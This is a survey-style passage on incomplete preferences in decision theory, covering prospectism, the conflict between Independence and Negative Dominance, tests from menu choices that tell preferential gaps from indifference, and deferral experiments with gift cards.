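Prospectism requires the agent to choose Pay, because both options give an even chance of each holiday and Pay has the higher expected payout. Stochastic Dominance alone does not settle the choice, since only Roll can give a holiday with $20. However, the premises Francis and Gustafsson use to defend it also require choosing Pay, if the agent prefers a holiday with $17 to the same holiday with a five-sixths chance of $20.25.

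In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody treats a similar case as a serious objection to prospectism. Roll will probably give the agent something they prefer, which seems to be a reason to choose it, but prospectism never gives this reason any weight. The objection proves less than it seems to, because expected utility theory also gives such reasons no separate weight, even when preferences are complete. For example, it can recommend a bet with a 40% chance of a large prize even though taking the bet will probably turn out worse than refusing it.

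Doody shows that requiring the sweetened gamble in Hare's case while permitting Roll also violates transitivity. Suppose the first box contains more than a dollar in cash in addition to its holiday, and we add to the second either a dollar or a lottery ticket that the agent values at less than a dollar. This position requires the agent to prefer the first box if the second contains the dollar, but not if it contains the ticket, since the ticket might win. Replacing the dollar with something worse therefore makes the second box permissible.

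| Position | Hare's case | Pay or Roll | Principles it must reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectism | sweetened gamble | Pay | Never Worse, including its weaker version |
| Competitiveness and LINK | either | either | Neutrality, Stochastic Dominance, and either transitivity or Orthogonal Equipoise |
| The mixed position | sweetened gamble | either | Never Worse and transitivity |

Doody does not endorse any of these positions but thinks the most promising responses are to reject either transitivity or Never Worse, Likely Better. Defenders of prospectism who reject Never Worse, Likely Better would have to explain why it seems right, and those who reject transitivity would risk being exploited through a series of trades. An agent whose preferences are a preorder already satisfies transitivity. If it also accepts Orthogonal Equipoise and dominance, it has to prefer Pay, even though it knows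 that Roll will probably give it something it prefers.

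## A conflict between Independence and Negative Dominance

An agent that compares lotteries by their expected scores can prefer a lottery to an alternative without preferring any of the lottery's possible outcomes to that alternative. In the running example, A has scores of (4,1), B has (1,4) and C has (2,2). The agent prefers neither A nor B to C, but it strictly prefers a fair coin toss between A and B to C, because the toss has expected scores of (2.5, 2.5).

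This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it strictly prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The rationale is that an agent receives only one of a lottery's prizes. If it does not care about gambling as such, its preference for the first lottery should come from preferring one of that lottery's prizes to one of the second's, and here it has no such preference.

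The principle is trivial when preferences are complete. Suppose the agent prefers no outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second. By completeness, it weakly prefers every outcome of the second to every outcome of the first, so no reasonable theory would recommend the first. When preferences are incomplete, an outcome that is not preferred to another need not be at most as good as it, so the principle becomes a real restriction.

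Agents with a multi-utility representation violate Negative Dominance whenever they have this pattern of preferences. For instance, if the utility functions are weighted averages of pay and fulfilment, the toss is worth 2.5 and C is worth 2 at every weighting, even though the functions disagree about whether A is better than C and whether B is better than C.

### Lederman's proof

One could attribute the conflict to the use of expected scores, which don't reflect how scores are paired within each outcome. A toss between (4,4) and (1,1) has the same expected scores, (2.5, 2.5), as the toss between A and B, but only the first offers a chance of something plainly better than C. Lederman considers this a good reason to doubt that expected scores settle every comparison, and so looks for a conflict that doesn't assume they do.

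The main result uses a much weaker premise, Unidimensional Expectations, which says that if a lottery's outcomes differ on only one score, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and getting its expected scores for sure. Such an agent values each score linearly when the other is fixed, and neither seeks nor avoids risk. Lederman also assumes that the agent ranks outcomes by the rule of the running example. If the scores can take any values, no preorder over lotteries satisfies both of these assumptions together with Independence and Negative Dominance.

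The proof fits the running example exactly. Each lottery below gives equal chances of the outcomes listed.

| Step | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,2), (4,2) | as good as C |
| 2 | (2,0), (2,4) | as good as C |
| 3 | (0,2), (4,2), (2,0), (2,4) | as good as C |
| 4 | (0,4), (4,2), (4,0), (2,4) | better than C |
| 5 | A, B | as good as the lottery in step 4 |

The first two steps apply Unidimensional Expectations. The third lottery is an even mixture of the first two, so by Independence it is also as good as C. Step 4 replaces (0,2) with (0,4) and (2,0) with (4,0). Each change raises one score without lowering the other, so by Independence the lottery improves.

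In step 5, we regroup the four outcomes into two pairs. The outcomes (4,2) and (4,0) have the same pay and an average fulfilment of 1, so an even chance of each is as good as A. The outcomes (0,4) and (2,4) have the same fulfilment and an average pay of 1, so an even chance of each is as good as B. By Independence, the whole lottery is as good as the toss between A and B. By transitivity, the agent prefers the toss to C, which violates Negative Dominance.

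### What the conflict depends on

The outcomes that the agent cannot rank against C lie in two separate areas, one with higher pay and lower fulfilment and the other with the reverse. A and B are in different areas, and the point halfway between them is better than C. This region of gaps is therefore not convex, since a convex region contains every point between any two of its members.

Lederman defends this feature by appealing to what makes preferences incomplete. Someone who can't decide whether to give up fulfilment for pay may also be unable to decide whether to give up pay for fulfilment, and a convex region would rule out having both kinds of indecision.

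The conflict does not depend on the strict rule about outcomes. The agent with exchange rates between one half and two prefers A to C, so the original toss produces no conflict for it. But it cannot rank C against (4, 0.5) or (0.5, 4), and a toss between those two has expected scores of (2.25, 2.25). Lederman extends the proof to agents with exchange rates, but the even chances in steps 1 and 2 produce the required gaps only if the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. This agent's highest rate is exactly four times its lowest, but the argument works if those two steps use three-to-one chances instead.

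Lederman also proves the conflict without assuming that the agent values the scores linearly. The proof uses two weaker assumptions about outcomes that differ on a single score. First, if the agent ranks three such outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Second, any lottery over such outcomes is as good as some sure outcome strictly between the lottery's best and worst outcomes. These assumptions allow extra pay to matter less as pay rises.

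Dropping all such assumptions removes the conflict. An agent represented by the set of all utility functions that never fall when a score rises satisfies both Independence and Negative Dominance. It does not prefer the toss to C, because one function in the set assigns 1 to every outcome at least as high as C on both scores and 0 to the rest, which gives C a higher expected utility than the toss. But the agent's preferences have many gaps. It cannot even rank C against an even chance of (0,2) or (4,2), although only pay is at stake.

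### Why this is not opaque sweetening

In the opaque boxes, the sweetened gamble may give A+ and the plain one may give A. The agent prefers A+ to A, so Negative Dominance allows it to prefer the sweetened gamble, even though the two outcomes occur on opposite sides of the coin. Stochastic Dominance requires that preference, so someone who accepts it can still accept Negative Dominance. Stochastic Dominance also does not require the agent to prefer the toss between A and B to C, because the toss has no chance of giving something at least as good as C, whereas C is certain to.

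Those who permit the plain gamble have already taken a side. Their principle permits an option if no alternative gives a preferred outcome in any state, so it also permits C over the toss, which is incompatible with Independence and Unidimensional Expectations together. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, gives them a further problem, because their principle conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations alone. A version with jobs uses two gambles on one coin:

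| Gamble | Heads | Tails | As good as |
|---|---|---|---|
| on pay | (0,4) | (8,4) | (4,4) |
| on fulfilment | (4,2) | (4,8) | (4,5) |

The agent should prefer the second gamble, since (4,5) is better than (4,4). But the agent has a preferential gap between the two gambles' outcomes on heads, and another between their outcomes on tails, so the statewise principle permits choosing the first. This is a serious objection, because the agent can completely rank the outcomes within each gamble.

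In 2008, economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied a stronger axiom than Negative Dominance, the Vagueness Sure Thing principle. Under this principle, if an agent has a gap between f₁ and g₁ and another between f₂ and g₂, it must also have a gap between the mixture of f₁ with f₂ and the mixture of g₁ with g₂ in the same proportion. In the running example, the agent has gaps between A and B+ and between B and A+. The axiom therefore requires a gap between a toss over A and B and a toss over B+ and A+, but Stochastic Dominance requires a preference between them.

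Manzini and Mariotti noticed this conflict. Their axiom applies whenever at least one way of pairing the outcomes leaves a gap in every pair, whereas Negative Dominance forbids preferring the first lottery to the second only when no outcome of the first is preferred to any outcome of the second. Manzini and Mariotti's representation theorem combines a utility function with a "vagueness" function and covers the convex case that Lederman sets aside.

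### A theory without Independence

An agent that satisfies Unidimensional Expectations and keeps both Negative Dominance and its preference gaps has to give up Independence. Lederman shows that such an agent can still have a fairly strong theory. Under its central axiom, Good Expectations, a lottery is as good as getting its expected scores for certain if the agent can rank all the lottery's outcomes against one another. The axiom makes the toss between (4,4) and (1,1) better than C, but it doesn't apply to the toss between A and B, because the agent can't rank A against B.

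Lederman proves that this axiom is consistent with Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance. When a lottery's outcomes are fully ranked, its best outcome scores at least as high as the lottery's expected score on both counts, and its worst outcome scores at most as high. So if one such lottery has better expected scores than another, its best outcome is better than the other's worst, as Negative Dominance requires. The theory also satisfies mixture continuity and a form of Independence restricted to cases where all the outcomes in the three lotteries are comparable with one another.

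The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell pointed out that Stochastic Dominance needs a more careful definition here. Suppose one lottery gives (2,2) with probability 0.7 and (0,0) otherwise, and another gives equal chances of (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). For each of these outcomes, the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to give something at least as good, so it dominates the second on the usual definition. But it has a 0.3 chance of a result worse than anything the second can give. On the corrected definition, one lottery dominates another if we can divide both into portions of equal probability and match them so that the dominant lottery's portion is at least as good in every match and better in at least one.

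The drawback of Lederman's theory is that steps 3 and 5 in the table both fail, though Negative Dominance requires only one of them to fail. The agent considers C exactly as good as each of the two lotteries, but not exactly as good as an even mixture of them. It also considers A and B exactly as good as the two halves of the lottery in step 4, but does not consider the toss between A and B exactly as good as the whole lottery.

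Economists have long known of agents that violate Independence. The usual explanation starts from Maurice Allais's examples, in which people give extra weight to safety, and mixing lotteries can change how safe they are. This explanation does not fit here, because those who defend such preferences normally regard them as optional, while a defender of Negative Dominance needs Independence to fail even for an agent with no aversion to risk. Lederman admits to having no explanation for this, and has found no utility function or set of functions that represents these preferences. It is also unclear whether a better theory could keep step 3 and reject only step 5.

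Negative Dominance is also demanding when the stakes are larger. Combined with the strict rule, it implies that the agent cannot prefer an even chance of (100,1) or (1,100) to a sure (1.1, 1.1). This is partly because the rule makes (100,1) and (1.1, 1.1) incomparable, but Negative Dominance also prevents the two large gains from counting together in the gamble's favor.

### The same conflict between people

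Independence is not the only principle that clashes with Negative Dominance. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, derive a conflict about value, with no appeal to Independence. Suppose that a career in law (A) and a life of poetry (B) are incomparable for the person who leads them, and that A+ is a slightly better career in law. A coin toss decides the lives of two people, Pia and Sam:

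| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| first | Pia A, Sam B | Pia B, Sam A |
| second | Pia A+, Sam A | Pia B, Sam B |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of law or poetry, but the second gives Pia a better version of law. The second lottery is therefore better according to a principle called Personal Good. This principle ranks one lottery above another if everyone has the same chance of existing under both, and the higher-ranked lottery gives somebody a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else equally good prospects. Personal Good is a weak form of the ex ante Pareto principle, which ranks lotteries by each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

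But neither outcome of the second lottery seems better than either outcome of the first. If both people become lawyers instead of one lawyer and one poet, only one person's life changes, and the new life is incomparable to the old one. Tarsney and colleagues assume that this makes the two outcomes incomparable overall, and that they remain incomparable after a small enough improvement to one life. Negative Dominance then implies that the second lottery is not better than the first, which contradicts Personal Good.

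Ranking one outcome above another whenever it is better for one person and not worse for the other leads to cycles. This rule therefore does not justify ranking the second lottery's heads outcome above the first's, even though it is better for Pia and not worse for Sam. Let A− and B− be slightly worse versions of the two careers, each still incomparable with the other career, and list Pia's life first in each pair. The rule then ranks (A,A−) above (A−,B), (A−,B) above (B,B−), (B,B−) above (B−,A), and (B−,A) above (A,A−).

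The argument also covers cases where B stands for never existing. Some theories of population ethics hold that adding a person with a moderately good life makes the world neither better nor worse nor equally good, and these theories cannot accept both Independence and Negative Dominance. Another version of the argument uses two groups instead of Pia and Sam, and distributions of welfare instead of individual lives. It applies to anyone who thinks that trade-offs, such as between total welfare and equality, make outcomes incomparable, provided that the incomparability doesn't depend on how the rest of the population fares.

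Denying Personal Good avoids the conflict. Some egalitarians deny it because it evaluates options by each person's prospects and gives no separate weight to how equal the resulting lives are. Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural for believers in incomparability to reject Negative Dominance. Their 2025 revision of the paper, retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, presents the result as a case against incomplete value. Tarsney (2025) lists it as forthcoming in the *Philosophical Review*.

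### Salary and vacation

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance outright. In their counterexample, an employer offers someone a job, with a choice between a known package and an even chance of two others:

| Package | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| known | $160,000 | 35 days |
| mystery, first possibility | $100,000 | 55 days |
| mystery, second possibility | $200,000 | 5 days |

The mystery option has an expected salary of $150,000 and an expected 30 days of vacation. A person who values both linearly would presumably prefer the known package, which offers more of both. But they may be unable to rank the known package against either possibility, because each offers more of one and less of the other. The preference then violates both Negative Dominance and Manzini and Mariotti's axiom.

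Francis and Gustafsson's explanation of opaque sweetening also applies here. The separate considerations, in this case salary and vacation, can add up across heads and tails even when the packages can't be compared overall.

Their example assumes that the considerations don't interact, as well as that value is linear in each. Someone who ranked jobs by pay × fulfilment would value each score linearly for any fixed level of the other, but would find the toss between A and B no better than C, since the product is 4 for all three jobs. Similarly, a large salary may be worth little to a person with only five days of vacation in which to spend it. When considerations interact like this, expected salary and expected vacation don't determine which option is better.

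Francis and Gustafsson take a second, more persuasive example from Gustafsson's work on population ethics. Suppose that a higher quality of life makes a world better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two worlds incomparable. Compare a world of middling size with an even chance of a much smaller or a much larger one, both with a higher quality of life. The gamble has the same expected population size and guarantees a higher quality of life, so it seems better than the middling world, even though each of its outcomes is incomparable with that world.

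### Which principle to give up

The conflict gives those who already doubted that preferences may be incomplete another argument. Lederman thinks it should raise our confidence in completeness, but only slightly. Suppose someone knows that neither of two lives is better and that they are not equally good, and nothing else is at stake. It is hard to see what reason we could give this person to form a preference. We may also learn little about comparing outcomes from difficulties about gambles. For example, people disagree about what a casino bet is worth, but their disagreement is no reason to doubt how to compare bundles of dollar bills.

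Giving up Independence resolves the first conflict while keeping Negative Dominance, but it does not resolve the second. There, someone who believes that some lives are incomparable would also have to give up Personal Good or one of the supporting assumptions. Giving up Independence also leaves the agent with violations of it that nobody has explained.

One can keep Independence, Personal Good and the whole multi-utility theory by rejecting Negative Dominance. Lederman worries that the agent would then have to care about features of a gamble as a whole, and that its choices would look bizarre. Offered A, B and C, it may take any of them, but offered only C and a coin toss between A and B, it must take the toss. Whether the agent chooses this way depends on its rule for choosing from menus. Maximality permits C when all three options are available, but Levi's rule, E-admissibility, excludes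 it, so an agent that follows Levi's rule doesn't show this pattern. Lederman finds that rule implausible too, because it permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available.

If gaps come from vagueness in "better", the preference for the toss is easy to explain. On every way of making "better" precise, the toss is better than C and so is at least one of A and B, though it is indeterminate which. Lederman grants that this would make the preference reasonable, but points out that it doesn't help those who think that some options are definitely incomparable.

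They can instead use Francis and Gustafsson's explanation, which assumes no hidden ranking of A, B and C, only separate considerations that the agent can average across the coin toss. Negative Dominance is therefore the easiest of the three to give up for an agent like the one in the running example, whose preferences are incomplete because it has no settled rate of exchange between two things it values independently. The case for giving it up is weaker when the considerations interact. This option is also unavailable to anyone who permits the plain gamble in opaque sweetening for Schoenfield's reasons. If an agent can't be required to choose a gamble whose outcome it doesn't prefer in any state, then it can't be required to choose the toss over C.

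## Telling a gap from indifference by choices from menus

The rules for choosing from menus and between lotteries take the agent's gaps as given, but an observer usually sees only the agent's choices. If the agent once takes A when offered A or B, it may prefer A, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap between them. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that an agent that has to choose will take something even if it can't rank the options, and an agent with complete preferences could have taken the same thing.

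Economists long avoided the problem by assuming completeness. In the revealed preference framework of Paul Samuelson and John Hicks, a consumer who picks one bundle when another is equally affordable counts as preferring the first. Wang notes that this leaves no room for incommensurable bundles. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) dispute the common belief that revealed preferences must be complete. They compare choices from several menus.

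### Two axioms about choice

Suppose the observer knows, for each menu S, the set c(S) of all the options that the agent finds acceptable on that menu. This set always has at least one member. Economists call c a choice correspondence. The traditional test of whether c is rational is the weak axiom of revealed preference:

- If x ∈ c(S), y ∈ S, and y ∈ c(T) for some menu T containing x, then y ∈ c(S).

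In words, if y is acceptable on some menu that includes x, then y is also acceptable on every menu that includes both and on which x is acceptable. When preferences are complete, this is reasonable because accepting y when x was available shows that y is at least as good as x. When preferences may be incomplete, it shows only that x is not better than y.

Eliaz and Ok's weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority allows for this:

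- If y ∈ S and, for every x ∈ c(S), there is a menu T containing x such that y ∈ c(T), then y ∈ c(S).

The traditional axiom makes an option y on a menu acceptable if y has been acceptable in the presence of at least one of the menu's acceptable options. The weaker axiom applies only if this is true of each of them.

Ribeiro's thesis *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental* (2016), which led to the article *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) with Gil Riella, explains what each axiom implies about preferences. The traditional axiom holds exactly when the acceptable options on every menu are the optimal ones under a single complete preorder. Eliaz and Ok proved that if their axiom holds, the acceptable options on every menu are the maximal ones under a single preorder, which may be incomplete. With finitely many options, the converse also holds, so the axiom is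 an exact test of maximal choice.

The axiom can be too strong on infinite menus. Suppose a menu contains B, the life of poetry, and infinitely many law jobs that all score 1 on fulfilment and pay 4, 5, 6 and so on. Only B is maximal, because for every law job there is a better-paid one. The job paying 4 is acceptable when B is the only alternative, so the axiom requires it to be acceptable here too, although the agent prefers every other law job to it. Lombardi (2007) identifies the extra condition behind this, which is that every rejected option must be worse than some acceptable option. The condition fails here because B, the only acceptable option, is not better than any of the law jobs.

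Ribeiro replaces the axiom with two weaker ones that characterise maximal choice exactly, even on infinite menus. Under the first, y is acceptable from a menu if, for every option on that menu, acceptable or not, y is acceptable from some menu containing that option. The second requires choices from pairs to be transitive. If the agent accepts only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}, it must accept only x from {x, z}.

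### Adding a third option

In the running example, the test compares the agent's choices with those of someone who is indifferent between A and B.

| Menu | Acceptable with a gap between A and B | Acceptable with indifference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A, B | A, B |
| {A, A+} | A+ | A+ |
| {A+, B} | A+, B | A+ |
| {A, A+, B} | A+, B | A+ |

Both agents accept A and B from the menu {A, B}. When A+ is added, the indifferent agent rejects both A and B, but the agent with the gap rejects only A. The second pattern violates both Sen's condition β and the traditional axiom, which requires A to be acceptable on the larger menu because B is acceptable there and A was acceptable when B was available. Eliaz and Ok's axiom doesn't require A to be acceptable on the larger menu, because A is never acceptable when A+ is available.

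The third option has to separate the pair, meaning that the agent strictly ranks it against one of the two but has a gap between it and the other. A+ does not separate A from C, because it is better than both, but B+ does, because it is better than C but not A. In the running example, every gap has a separating option. A+ works for five of the nine gaps and B+ for three others. The last gap is between A+ and B+. No option is better than either, but A separates them because it is worse than A+ and has a gap with B+.

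*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on AI alignment, uses the term "strong incompleteness" for preferences that contain such a triple. Its example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

### Observing every acceptable option

The test assumes that the observer sees every option the agent would accept, although people usually take just one. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes, lists this among the standard assumptions that can easily fail. If the agent always takes A from {A, B} and A+ from {A+, B}, its choices look like those of someone who ranks A+ first, A second and B third. The observer can still detect a gap from single choices if they look intransitive, as when the agent takes A from {A, B} and B from {A+, B}, but an agent with gaps need not choose this way.

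*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021) reports an experiment in which 138 subjects saw 50 menus of two to four items and could select as many items as they liked from each. Each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. A random draw then picked one menu for payment. Subjects who had selected everything on it received an item at random. The others made a final choice and lost some of their cash if they switched to an item they had not selected. This penalises selecting an inferior item, but selecting several equally good ones costs nothing.

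Subjects selected both items on 16% of the two-item menus. For 100 of the 138 subjects, removing at most 15 of their 50 choices made the rest consistent with a complete ranking that allows ties. Of these subjects' rankings, 83% contained at least one indifference between different items.

The analysis, which was not designed to find gaps, would treat some of them as mistakes. The agent in the running example would select both options from {A, B} and from {A+, B}, but only A+ from {A, A+}. These three choices satisfy Eliaz and Ok's axiom, but no complete ranking fits them all, so the method would have to discard one.

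Cajueiro and Ribeiro, in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing for incomplete preferences becomes computationally hard, and may require infinitely many observations, when the observer can't choose which menus the agent faces. They develop methods for this case, including for data that record only some of the options a person would choose, and apply them to three existing experiments.

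The observer also has to assume that the agent considers the whole menu. Ribeiro discusses models in which an agent first narrows the menu to a shortlist and then applies a complete ranking to it. Without limits on the shortlist, such a model can explain any choices, because we can suppose that the agent is indifferent between all the options and always shortlists exactly the ones it accepts. When the agent does not accept A from {A, A+, B}, this is evidence of a gap only if it rejected A because A+ is better, and not because it overlooked A.

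### Pairs that no option separates

Suppose A+, B+ and C are the only options. The agent prefers both A+ and B+ to C and has a gap between A+ and B+. It accepts both A+ and B+ whenever both are available, and never accepts C when either is available. An agent that is indifferent between A+ and B+ makes the same choices, so choices from menus of these options cannot distinguish the gap from indifference.

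Eliaz and Ok handle such cases with a condition called regularity. A preorder is regular if, for every gap, some third option separates the pair. The agent's preferences over all six outcomes are regular, but its preferences over A+, B+ and C alone are not.

Ribeiro shows that regularity doesn't restrict which choices we can explain. For any preorder, exactly one regular preorder keeps all its weak preferences and has the same strict preferences. We construct it by turning a gap between two options into indifference whenever both are strictly better than the same options and strictly worse than the same options. The result is transitive because options joined in this way have the same strict comparisons with everything else. It has the same maximal options as the original on every menu because maximality depends only on strict preference.

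Ribeiro also defines indifference in terms of choices, calling two options behaviourally indifferent if we can replace one with the other on any menu without changing whether the agent accepts it or which of the remaining options the agent accepts. A and B fail this test because, when the alternative is A+, the agent rejects A but accepts B. If a regular preorder explains the agent's choices, its indifferences are exactly the behavioural ones. Choosing the regular preorder therefore means calling two options indifferent whenever transitivity and the agent's strict preferences allow it.

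A lottery can serve as the missing separator. Mixing a 1% chance of C into A+ lowers the expected scores from (5,2) to (4.97,2). The agent prefers A+ to this lottery but has a gap between the lottery and B+, so the lottery separates A+ from B+. The same method works whenever preferences satisfy Independence and mixture continuity and the agent strictly ranks one of the two options in a gap against some lottery. Mixing a small chance of that lottery into the option produces a separator. By Independence, the mixture is strictly better or worse than the original option. By mixture continuity, if the chance is small enough, there is still a gap between the mixture and the other option.

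### Sequences of trades

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses the agent's strict preferences to determine which sequences of trades are rational. Swapping indifferent options can never lead the agent to a worse outcome, but swapping options across a gap can. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, defines indifference much as Broome defines equality in value. Two options are indifferent if the same options are better than each of them and the same options are worse than each of them. This holds exactly when swapping the two never turns a harmless sequence of trades into one that leaves the agent with something worse than it started with.

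To see why, suppose the agent starts with z and reaches x through a harmless sequence, so z is not better than x. If the same options are better than x and y, then z is not better than y either, and the agent can safely swap x for y. But if z is better than y and not better than x, the same swap makes the sequence harmful. In the running example, trading A+ for B is harmless. If the agent then swaps B for A, it ends up with something worse than it started with. (Options that are worse than one of the pair but not the other cause the same problem when the swap comes first.)

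An agent with gaps can avoid sequences like this, which raise the worry about money pumps. In *Randomization vs. selection*, Danan shows that always randomising between incomparable options can lead to monetary losses, which the agent can prevent by deliberately selecting one. So the absence of losses is not evidence that an agent has no gaps.

Mandler concludes that we cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness by an agent's behaviour in one-shot choices. This is consistent with Eliaz and Ok, because the menu test finds a gap between A and B only if we assume that indifference is transitive. One reason to assume this is that an agent that treated A+ and B as interchangeable, and B and A as well, could trade its way from A+ down to A.

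Mandler also uses the distinction to explain why people often can't strictly rank their options, even though classical economic theory implies that indifference is rare. Once preferences can be incomplete, most of these cases are gaps, and almost no indifference remains.

### Small bonuses and small costs

Leonard Savage suggested another test in 1954. If someone who takes A over B is indifferent, adding any bonus to B, however small, should make them take B. If they strictly prefer A, a small enough bonus should not change their choice. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, turns this into a theorem by distinguishing an agent's behaviour from its tastes.

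Danan's example translates easily into pay and fulfilment. An agent always takes the job with the higher total score and breaks ties by pay. It takes A, at (4,1), over B, at (1,4), but if B's fulfilment rises to 4.001, it takes B. These choices are compatible with three different accounts of its tastes:

- It likes jobs exactly in the order in which it chooses them.
- It cares only about the total and uses pay as an arbitrary tie-breaker.
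- It is indifferent between all jobs.

Danan assumes that tastes are continuous, which rules out the first account, and that a small change can always make an option better, which rules out the third. That leaves the second account, in which the agent is indifferent between A and B.

The theorem also assumes that tastes are complete, and without that assumption the test can misclassify an agent. Suppose the agent in the running example settles all its gaps by the total score and then by pay. It makes the choices just described, because the total respects all its strict preferences. Savage's test would imply that the agent is indifferent between A and B and strictly prefers A+ to B, but it has a gap in both cases.

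Small bonuses reveal a gap if they fail to change the agent's choice in both directions. Suppose the agent keeps A when offered B+ and, on another occasion, keeps B when offered A+. If its preferences were complete and transitive, A would be better than itself, because A would be at least as good as B+, which is better than B, which is at least as good as A+, which is better than A. An agent that follows Bewley's inertia rule, giving up what it has only for something it prefers, would choose this way. Someone with complete preferences who values things more once they own them would also choose this way, so the observer has to rule that out.

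In a 2005 dissertation abstract, Danan proposes using small costs instead, assuming that someone is undecided between two options exactly when they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing now. A small reward for committing now would get an indifferent person to commit, but a person with a gap may give it up for time to reflect. The assumption is substantial because it excludes people who have a gap but expect that reflection won't help.

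### When indifference is thick

An agent may also fail to notice small differences. Suppose someone cares only about pay but notices a difference only if it is at least 2 units. They would accept either of two jobs paying 10 and 11. If we add a job paying 12, they reject the job paying 10 and keep the other two. A, B and A+ produce the same pattern, so the menu test would indicate a gap between the jobs paying 10 and 11. An observer might conclude that the person is torn between two goods, when they care about only one and can't perceive it precisely.

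R. Duncan Luce modelled such preferences in 1956, using cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar as an example. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) studied a similar kind of indifference with lines on a screen. The 113 subjects chose between pairs of lines and earned about 33 cents more for each extra pixel of length in the line they chose. They knew that one line was always longer. In half the trials, they could let the computer toss a coin instead of choosing.

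Anyone who wanted more money had a reason to prefer the longer line, but only 21 subjects never chose the coin toss. When the lines differed by one pixel, subjects chose the toss in 105 of 565 trials. When they differed by five pixels, and selecting the shorter line cost $1.67, they still chose it in 84. Their apparent lack of preference often survived a sweetening of more than a dollar, although pay was the only thing at stake. (Duffy and Smith acknowledge that some subjects may have chosen the toss because they liked randomising.)

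A fourth option lets the observer rule out the simplest version of this explanation. Suppose each option has a single value, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its value is higher by at least a fixed threshold t. The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so these two differences in value add up to at least 2t. It doesn't prefer A+ to B or B+ to A, so those two differences add up to less than 2t. But both sums equal the combined value of A+ and B+ minus the combined value of A and B, so no fixed threshold can explain the agent's choices among these four options.

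Thresholds that vary from trial to trial are harder to rule out. Duffy and Smith's subjects faced each pair of lines five times with the coin toss available. In 518 cases, a subject chose the toss at least once for a given pair, but the subject chose it all five times in only three of these cases. An observer who sees each menu only once could mistake this variation for a stable gap.

### What is testable and what is a convention

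Some claims about an agent's preferences are testable if the observer sees every acceptable option on every menu and the agent considers the whole menu. Choices from three menus, {A, B}, {A+, B} and {A, A+}, can show that no complete preorder fits. Choices can also show that no preorder fits, complete or incomplete, as when an agent accepts only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z}, but both x and z from {x, z}. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incompleteness and intransitivity in the same data on choice under uncertainty, so an observer can't assume that a preorder will fit real people's choices.

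When no available option separates a pair, whether the pair counts as indifferent is a matter of convention. Under regularity it does, but a new option may later separate the pair. If the preference is a preorder, one separating option shows that the pair was not indifferent, but no finite number of failed attempts to find one establishes indifference if there may always be further options.

Calling the relation between A and B a gap when A+ separates them also depends on the convention that indifference is transitive. Stewart's redescription instead gives the agent complete preferences with intransitive indifference, and no choice from any menu would refute it. Mandler's trades show why intransitive indifference would be a poor guide to which swaps are safe, but not that the redescription is false.

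A preference gap and indifference may still lead to different behaviour after the agent has narrowed down the menu. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) makes this point about collective choice. If a society can't compare the remaining options, it may deliberate further, but if it is indifferent between them, it may pick one at random.

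## Tests that use deferral, randomisation and repeated choice

Experimenters cannot distinguish a preferential gap from indifference by observing choices from menus when no third option separates the pair. They can learn more by letting the agent defer the choice, ask for a mixture of the options, or choose from the same menu many times.

### Putting off the choice

In Georgios Gerasimou's model of dominant choice, an agent chooses from a menu only if the menu has an optimal option, and otherwise defers. The agent in the running example takes A+ from {A, A+} but defers on {A, B}, {A+, B} and {A+, B+}. An agent that was indifferent between two options would select both rather than defer. This test needs only the two options being compared, so it works for A+ and B+ even when C is the only other outcome, where the menu test fails.

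In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) tested the model on 50 menus of gift cards. The forced-choice half is the gift-card experiment already described, in which subjects had to select at least one item. In the free-choice half, subjects could instead answer "I'm not choosing now". If a menu they had deferred was later used for payment, they had to choose from it then, with no new information, and received £2.10 in cash instead of £2.40. Of the 282 subjects, Gerasimou excluded nine who always deferred or always selected everything.

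A computer program compared each subject's answers with the predictions of three models: complete preferences, maximality and dominant choice. It checked all 209,527 incomplete preorders on six items. A partly correct answer counted as a fraction of a mistake, such as half a mistake if the model predicted two items and the subject selected only one of them. A model fitted well if it left at most five mistakes in 50 decisions. Every simulated subject who chose at random had at least 13.9 mistakes.

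| Best-fitting model | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete preferences, maximality | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete preferences, dominant choice | 0 | 37 |
| None within five mistakes | 61 | 61 |
| All subjects | 138 | 135 |

Gerasimou (2026), the newest summary of the study, reports that around 55% of subjects were well explained, 33% best by complete preferences and 22% best by incomplete ones. Ties were assigned to complete preferences, so the method is biased against finding incomplete ones. Of the 37 subjects who fitted the dominant choice model, 30 showed indifference between some items and incomparability between others.

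Subjects do not seem to have deferred just to finish sooner. They took about 6 seconds to defer on a menu of two items, 10 seconds on three and 13 on four. They deferred on 12% of two-item menus, 7% of three-item menus and 4% of four-item menus. This decline fits the model if most gaps in a subject's preferences were between items the subject liked less, because a larger menu is more likely to contain an item the subject prefers to both.

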